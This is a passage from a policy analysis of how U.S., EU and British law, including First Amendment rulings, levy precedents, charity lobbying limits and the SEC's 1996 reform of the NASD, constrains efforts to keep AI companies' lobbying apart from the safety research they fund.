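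A company that lobbies with its own profits is in a stronger legal position than any grantee. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on companies' independent spending in elections. The law had allowed companies to set up political committees for this purpose, but the Court said that a committee is a separate association, so the company itself still could not speak. A separate affiliate had been enough in *Regan* because the group was asking for a subsidy.

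The Supreme Court also rejected most of the reasons a regulator might give for limiting AI companies' political spending. It held that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is rich, and that influence over officials, or access to them, isn't corruption. The case was about elections, but a ban on lobbying would probably fare no better, given the separate right to petition. Unless the Court changes its mind, the Constitution therefore almost completely bars regulators from silencing a funder. It does little to stop them from requiring a publicly funded programme to keep its money, staff and premises apart from advocacy.

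### What a compulsory levy may pay for

A levy like Britain's on gambling would stop AI companies from withdrawing their money, but in the United States it would raise another First Amendment problem, because people can object to being made to pay for speech they disagree with.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) reviews earlier rulings on objections to compulsory funding of speech. Lawyers had to pay dues to a state bar, and teachers had to pay fees to a union, but neither body could spend that money on political speech unrelated to its regulatory purpose. In 1997 the Court upheld a levy for advertising California tree fruit because it was part of a wider scheme that regulated the market. In 2001 it struck down a similar levy on mushroom growers because the levy's only real purpose was to fund advertising. In 2018 the Court ended compulsory fees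 for public-sector unions altogether.

The beef levy closely resembled the mushroom levy. Ranchers complained that advertising beef in general undercut their efforts to sell American, grain-fed or Angus beef as better. But the Supreme Court ruled that the beef advertisements were the government's own speech. Congress had set the basic message, and the Agriculture Secretary appointed half of the committee that designed the campaigns, could remove any member, and had the final say over every word. Taxpayers have no right to withhold money from government messages they dislike, even when the money comes from a levy on one industry.

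The designer of a safety levy therefore has to weigh legal safety against the independence of the research. The levy is legally safest when officials control the message, which is tolerable for a beef advertisement but not for research. If a cabinet secretary could veto every sentence of a study on AI risks, the levy would replace the companies' influence with the government's.

Congress could instead require safety tests and use the levy to pay for them, making the payments part of a wider regulatory scheme, as the tree fruit levy was. Or it could rely on a case from 2000 in which the Court let a university charge students a fee to support student groups, provided that the university ignored the groups' viewpoints when dividing the money. Scientists who award grants on merit could claim to do something similar. The legal risk would also depend on what the levy funded, since running tests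 on a model is less obviously speech than publishing a report about them. But these are arguments by analogy, and a court might not accept them for AI research.

The Constitution supports the firewall, at least for a privately run levy. The body that spends the money would have to keep it out of unrelated politics, because any company required to pay could sue if it didn't.

Officials also have to exercise their control in practice. *Constitutionality of Checkoff Programs* (Leeds, 2020) describes a 2016 lawsuit by R-CALF, a ranchers' group, over the Montana Beef Council, a private body that spent part of the national beef levy. R-CALF argued that ranchers were being forced to pay for private speech. The Agriculture Department responded by signing agreements that let it approve state councils' advertising, and in 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that this made the advertising government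 speech. Because the levy's legal defence depends on the department's control, the fact that Farm Action could not find approvals for the Montana council after 2020 is more serious than a filing problem.

### How much a charity may lobby

Under tax law, a charity can lose its tax exemption if a "substantial part" of its activities consists of attempts to influence legislation, but the law doesn't define "substantial". In 1955 one appeals court thought less than 5 per cent of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial, but in 1972 another refused to use a percentage.

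Since 1976, most public charities have been able to choose a sliding-scale limit on their lobbying spending. Churches and private foundations can't. The limit depends on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes each year.

| Part of the institute's spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
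| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total | | $650,000 |

This scale caps a charity's lobbying spending at $1 million, a limit that applies once its annual budget reaches $17 million. The institute may spend up to a quarter of its limit, or $162,500, urging the public to contact legislators. It pays a 25 per cent tax on any spending above the main limit, so spending $750,000 on lobbying would incur a $25,000 tax. It risks losing its tax exemption only if its spending, measured over four years, normally exceeds the limit by more than half.

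Many lawyers recommend the rule to charities because it is clear and easy to audit, but it is a weak firewall. The institute could spend the entire $650,000 lobbying on the bills its funders care about most, and that is more than the AI Safety Fund's average grant of about $400,000.

The scale also omits a lot of spending that can help lobbyists. Suppose the institute spends $3 million on a study which finds that outside auditors often miss dangerous behaviour in AI models, then publishes it without ever contacting a legislator. A company that funds the institute then sends lobbyists with copies to every office in the Illinois legislature. The institute's lobbying total is zero, and the lobbyists' wages count as the company's expense. Under Treasury rules, research can be reclassified as lobbying if a charity prepared it mainly for a campaign about a bill, but another organisation's later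 use of an ordinary study doesn't normally count. Counting it would be unfair, because scientists can't control who quotes them.

Unpaid work doesn't count under the sliding scale either. If a company's policy director sits on the institute's board and lobbies on the company's payroll, the institute has spent nothing on that lobbying. Most comments to federal agencies also don't count toward the limit.

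Tax law makes lobbying more expensive for companies and their trade associations but doesn't cap it. A company can't deduct most lobbying costs. If it spends $1 million on safety research instead, it may be able to deduct the full amount and save up to $210,000 at the 21 per cent corporate rate. Members of a trade association also can't deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying, which is why the association has to report that share or pay a tax.

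The Justice Department's *American Society of Association Executives v. United States* describes a challenge to this rule. An association chose not to notify its members, paid $56,900 in tax, and sued for a refund, arguing that the law penalised its speech. The trial court upheld the law, citing *Regan*. A tax of this kind would hardly deter an AI company that expects a bill to cost it billions.

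### What an agency cannot see

Even where the law allows a firewall, an agency has to detect breaches to enforce it, and informal contact is the easiest breach to hide. Federal lobbying reports come out quarterly and list the issues, the amount spent and the institutions contacted, but not individual meetings or the officials who attended. They also don't cover conversations inside a company, such as a policy director asking the head of the research programme what a grantee is about to publish.

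Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews because most information about industry influence isn't public, and they caution that political influence is hard to measure. Researchers who use public sources find plenty of material but can't say how complete it is. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence, including former officials taking jobs with AI companies. Such a count depends on what journalists noticed and chose to report, and a case that fits a pattern doesn't prove that the company changed a policy.

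An agency could partly solve this problem by requiring a programme's staff to log every contact with a funder's policy department. An inspector could then compare the log with calendars and emails. Staff could still make false entries, but more people would have to take part in the deception.

Grant officers who act on how they expect funders to react may leave no record for regulators to find. An officer who drops a study of missed safety tests because she expects the funders to dislike it may not write down her reason or even admit it to herself. Increasing the regulator's budget would not change that.

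Anyone can read a list of grants to see which questions were funded, but an agency would struggle to decide whether the list is biased. It would need an idea of what researchers should have studied instead. Wei and colleagues asked 17 interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Fifteen interviews mentioned preventing harm, but no other goal came up in more than seven. An agency that ordered a fund to study different questions would also be steering research itself, perhaps for political reasons.

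Widespread industry contact doesn't prove that the policy process has failed. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so an investigator has to show both. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 were concerned about the level of influence but didn't think companies had captured American AI policy.

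### Voluntary programmes and a small agency

An agency that found a problem in a voluntary programme would have few ways to correct it. The Frontier Model Forum voluntarily promised not to lobby and can withdraw that promise. If it broke the promise while still displaying it on its website, the Federal Trade Commission might argue that it had deceived the public, but the commission would have to show that the deception mattered to consumers. A state attorney general could intervene if a charity spent a restricted gift on lobbying, and a donor could sue under a grant agreement. None of these actions would let a federal agency appoint outside reviewers, see rejected proposals or rewrite the Forum's by-laws.

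The agency with the most relevant expertise, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, isn't a regulator. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it works with companies that agree to cooperate, and it can't fine a developer or order one to hand over a model. Its funding of $10 million a year is only a third more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying from July to September 2026.

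In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. According to the Associated Press, the administration hired and dismissed a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

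The centre's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both may be right. But an agency that enforces a firewall must be able to annoy powerful companies, and staff whose directors don't last a year have little protection if those companies complain to the White House.

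President Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned the centre's purpose if companies are also meant to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Congress could fix the budget, leadership and legal powers. These obstacles are serious today, but they are political choices, unlike the limits that come from the First Amendment.

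### How the SEC reorganised the brokers' regulator

American financial regulation shows what an agency with stronger powers can do. In the 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of its members traded as dealers. The NASD was therefore supposed to discipline the firms on which its market business depended.

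Dealers made money from the gap between what they paid for a share and the higher price they sold it for. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the gap could be as small as 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never used odd eighths, which kept the gap at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

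The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, investigated. In August 1996 it concluded that the NASD had failed to police its dealers properly and had let them have too much influence over regulation. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to a list of changes:

- Public and other non-industry members would fill at least half of the seats on its main board and on the boards of its regulatory and market subsidiaries.
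- Regulatory staff would decide for themselves which cases to investigate and prosecute, independently of members' commercial interests.
- The NASD would spend another $100 million over five years on enforcement and market surveillance.

A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended the separation in 1995, and the NASD had already moved regulation into a separate subsidiary by the time the SEC acted. The settlement with the SEC committed the NASD to a reorganisation it could otherwise have reversed. The NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq over the following decade, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

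The SEC could insist on separation because Congress had given it broad power over the NASD. A securities association has to register with the SEC, which can inspect its records, subpoena its staff and change its rules. The SEC can also censure the association, limit its activities, remove its directors, or suspend or revoke its registration. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to a registered association, so the NASD's members couldn't avoid oversight by resigning.

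FINRA works under the same supervision. It files most proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. The SEC also examines FINRA's work, and brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Even if it copied FINRA's by-laws, an AI standards body would lack the outside pressure that made the NASD change unless Congress passed a law. Without such a law, a company could leave the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning if it disliked a ruling, and no agency could demand a more independent board.

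If Congress gave an AI body compulsory powers, it would probably also have to provide a supervisor. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use on its own. The supervisor would also need resources. The SEC spends roughly $2 billion a year, about 200 times the budget of the AI testing centre.

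The 1996 settlement separated regulation from the business of running a market but did not restrict lobbying by securities firms, which continued to lobby Congress through their trade association and with their own money. A federal agency with good statutory powers can therefore make a safety body independent of its funders, but this does not keep the funders out of politics, and the First Amendment would make such a restriction very hard to impose.

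### Options in the EU and Britain

European governments have more freedom than American ones to limit political spending. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, a ban that American courts would almost certainly strike down.

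The EU also has stronger powers over AI companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. But these powers exist to control risks from the models and don't cover how a company runs a research fund. On lobbying, the Commission relies mostly on transparency. Its senior officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists and should meet only those on a public register. An outsider could compare the dates of those meetings with the publication dates of industry-funded studies, which would be much harder in Washington.

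Britain limits what outside groups can spend on campaigning before a general election, and companies need their shareholders' approval for political donations of more than £5,000 a year. Britain's lobbying register is weak because it covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff. The AI Security Institute is better funded than the American centre but, like it, depends on companies' cooperation. The gambling levy is probably Britain's most useful precedent for research funding, and Parliament could copy it for AI without first having to win a case about compelled speech.

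### The levers that remain

American officials still have several ways to encourage separation without restricting anyone's right to lobby. The simplest is to attach conditions to grants. Federal rules already stop grantees from charging most lobbying costs to their grants, and *Rust* suggests that an agency could also ask for separate accounts, staff and premises. Congress could, for example, offer $5 million to a joint safety fund on condition that an independent administrator chose the projects and published every result. Companies that refused would have to explain why they preferred to keep control.

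Procurement gives the government more influence over companies that don't need grants. An agency could refuse to buy AI models unless an auditor who met its independence rules had tested them. Federal law also bars government contractors from contributing to federal election campaigns, a rare case in which taking public money limits how a firm may spend its own. An appeals court upheld the ban for individual contractors in 2015 as a protection against the buying of contracts. But the ban doesn't stop a contractor's executives from giving personally, as the Brockmans did to Leading the Future. Officials also can't cancel a contract just because a company opposed their bill, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation.

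Settlements can go further than legislation because the organization agrees to the terms, as the NASD did in 1996 and the tobacco companies did in 1998. In both cases the government had a strong legal claim and years of evidence. A state that caught an AI company deceiving the public about its safety research could ask for an independent research fund as part of the remedy, but it couldn't get one from a company that had broken no law.

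A licence to sell the most powerful models would give a regulator permanent power over the companies that need one, as the gambling levy shows. The regulator could require licence holders to pay for research, give approved researchers access to their models, and belong to a standards body under federal supervision. Congress has created no such licence, and the companies with the most at stake would lobby over every clause of a bill to create one. A licence that required a company to give up lobbying would probably fail for the same reason as the ban on editorials by broadcasters.

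Disclosure is the form of regulation that courts have been most willing to accept. Even in *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld rules that made political spenders identify themselves. Justice Thomas objected because he feared that donors would face retaliation. But in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, after finding that the state had collected far more information than it needed.

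Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter controls on political money, calls for fuller disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that outside spending must be independent of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending, which would take a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. A much smaller reform would add a question to the quarterly lobbying report. A company that lobbied on an AI bill would have to list the safety programmes it paid for and any of their studies that its lobbyists had given to officials. Legislators could then see that the same company had funded both the lobbying and the research while they were still considering the bill.
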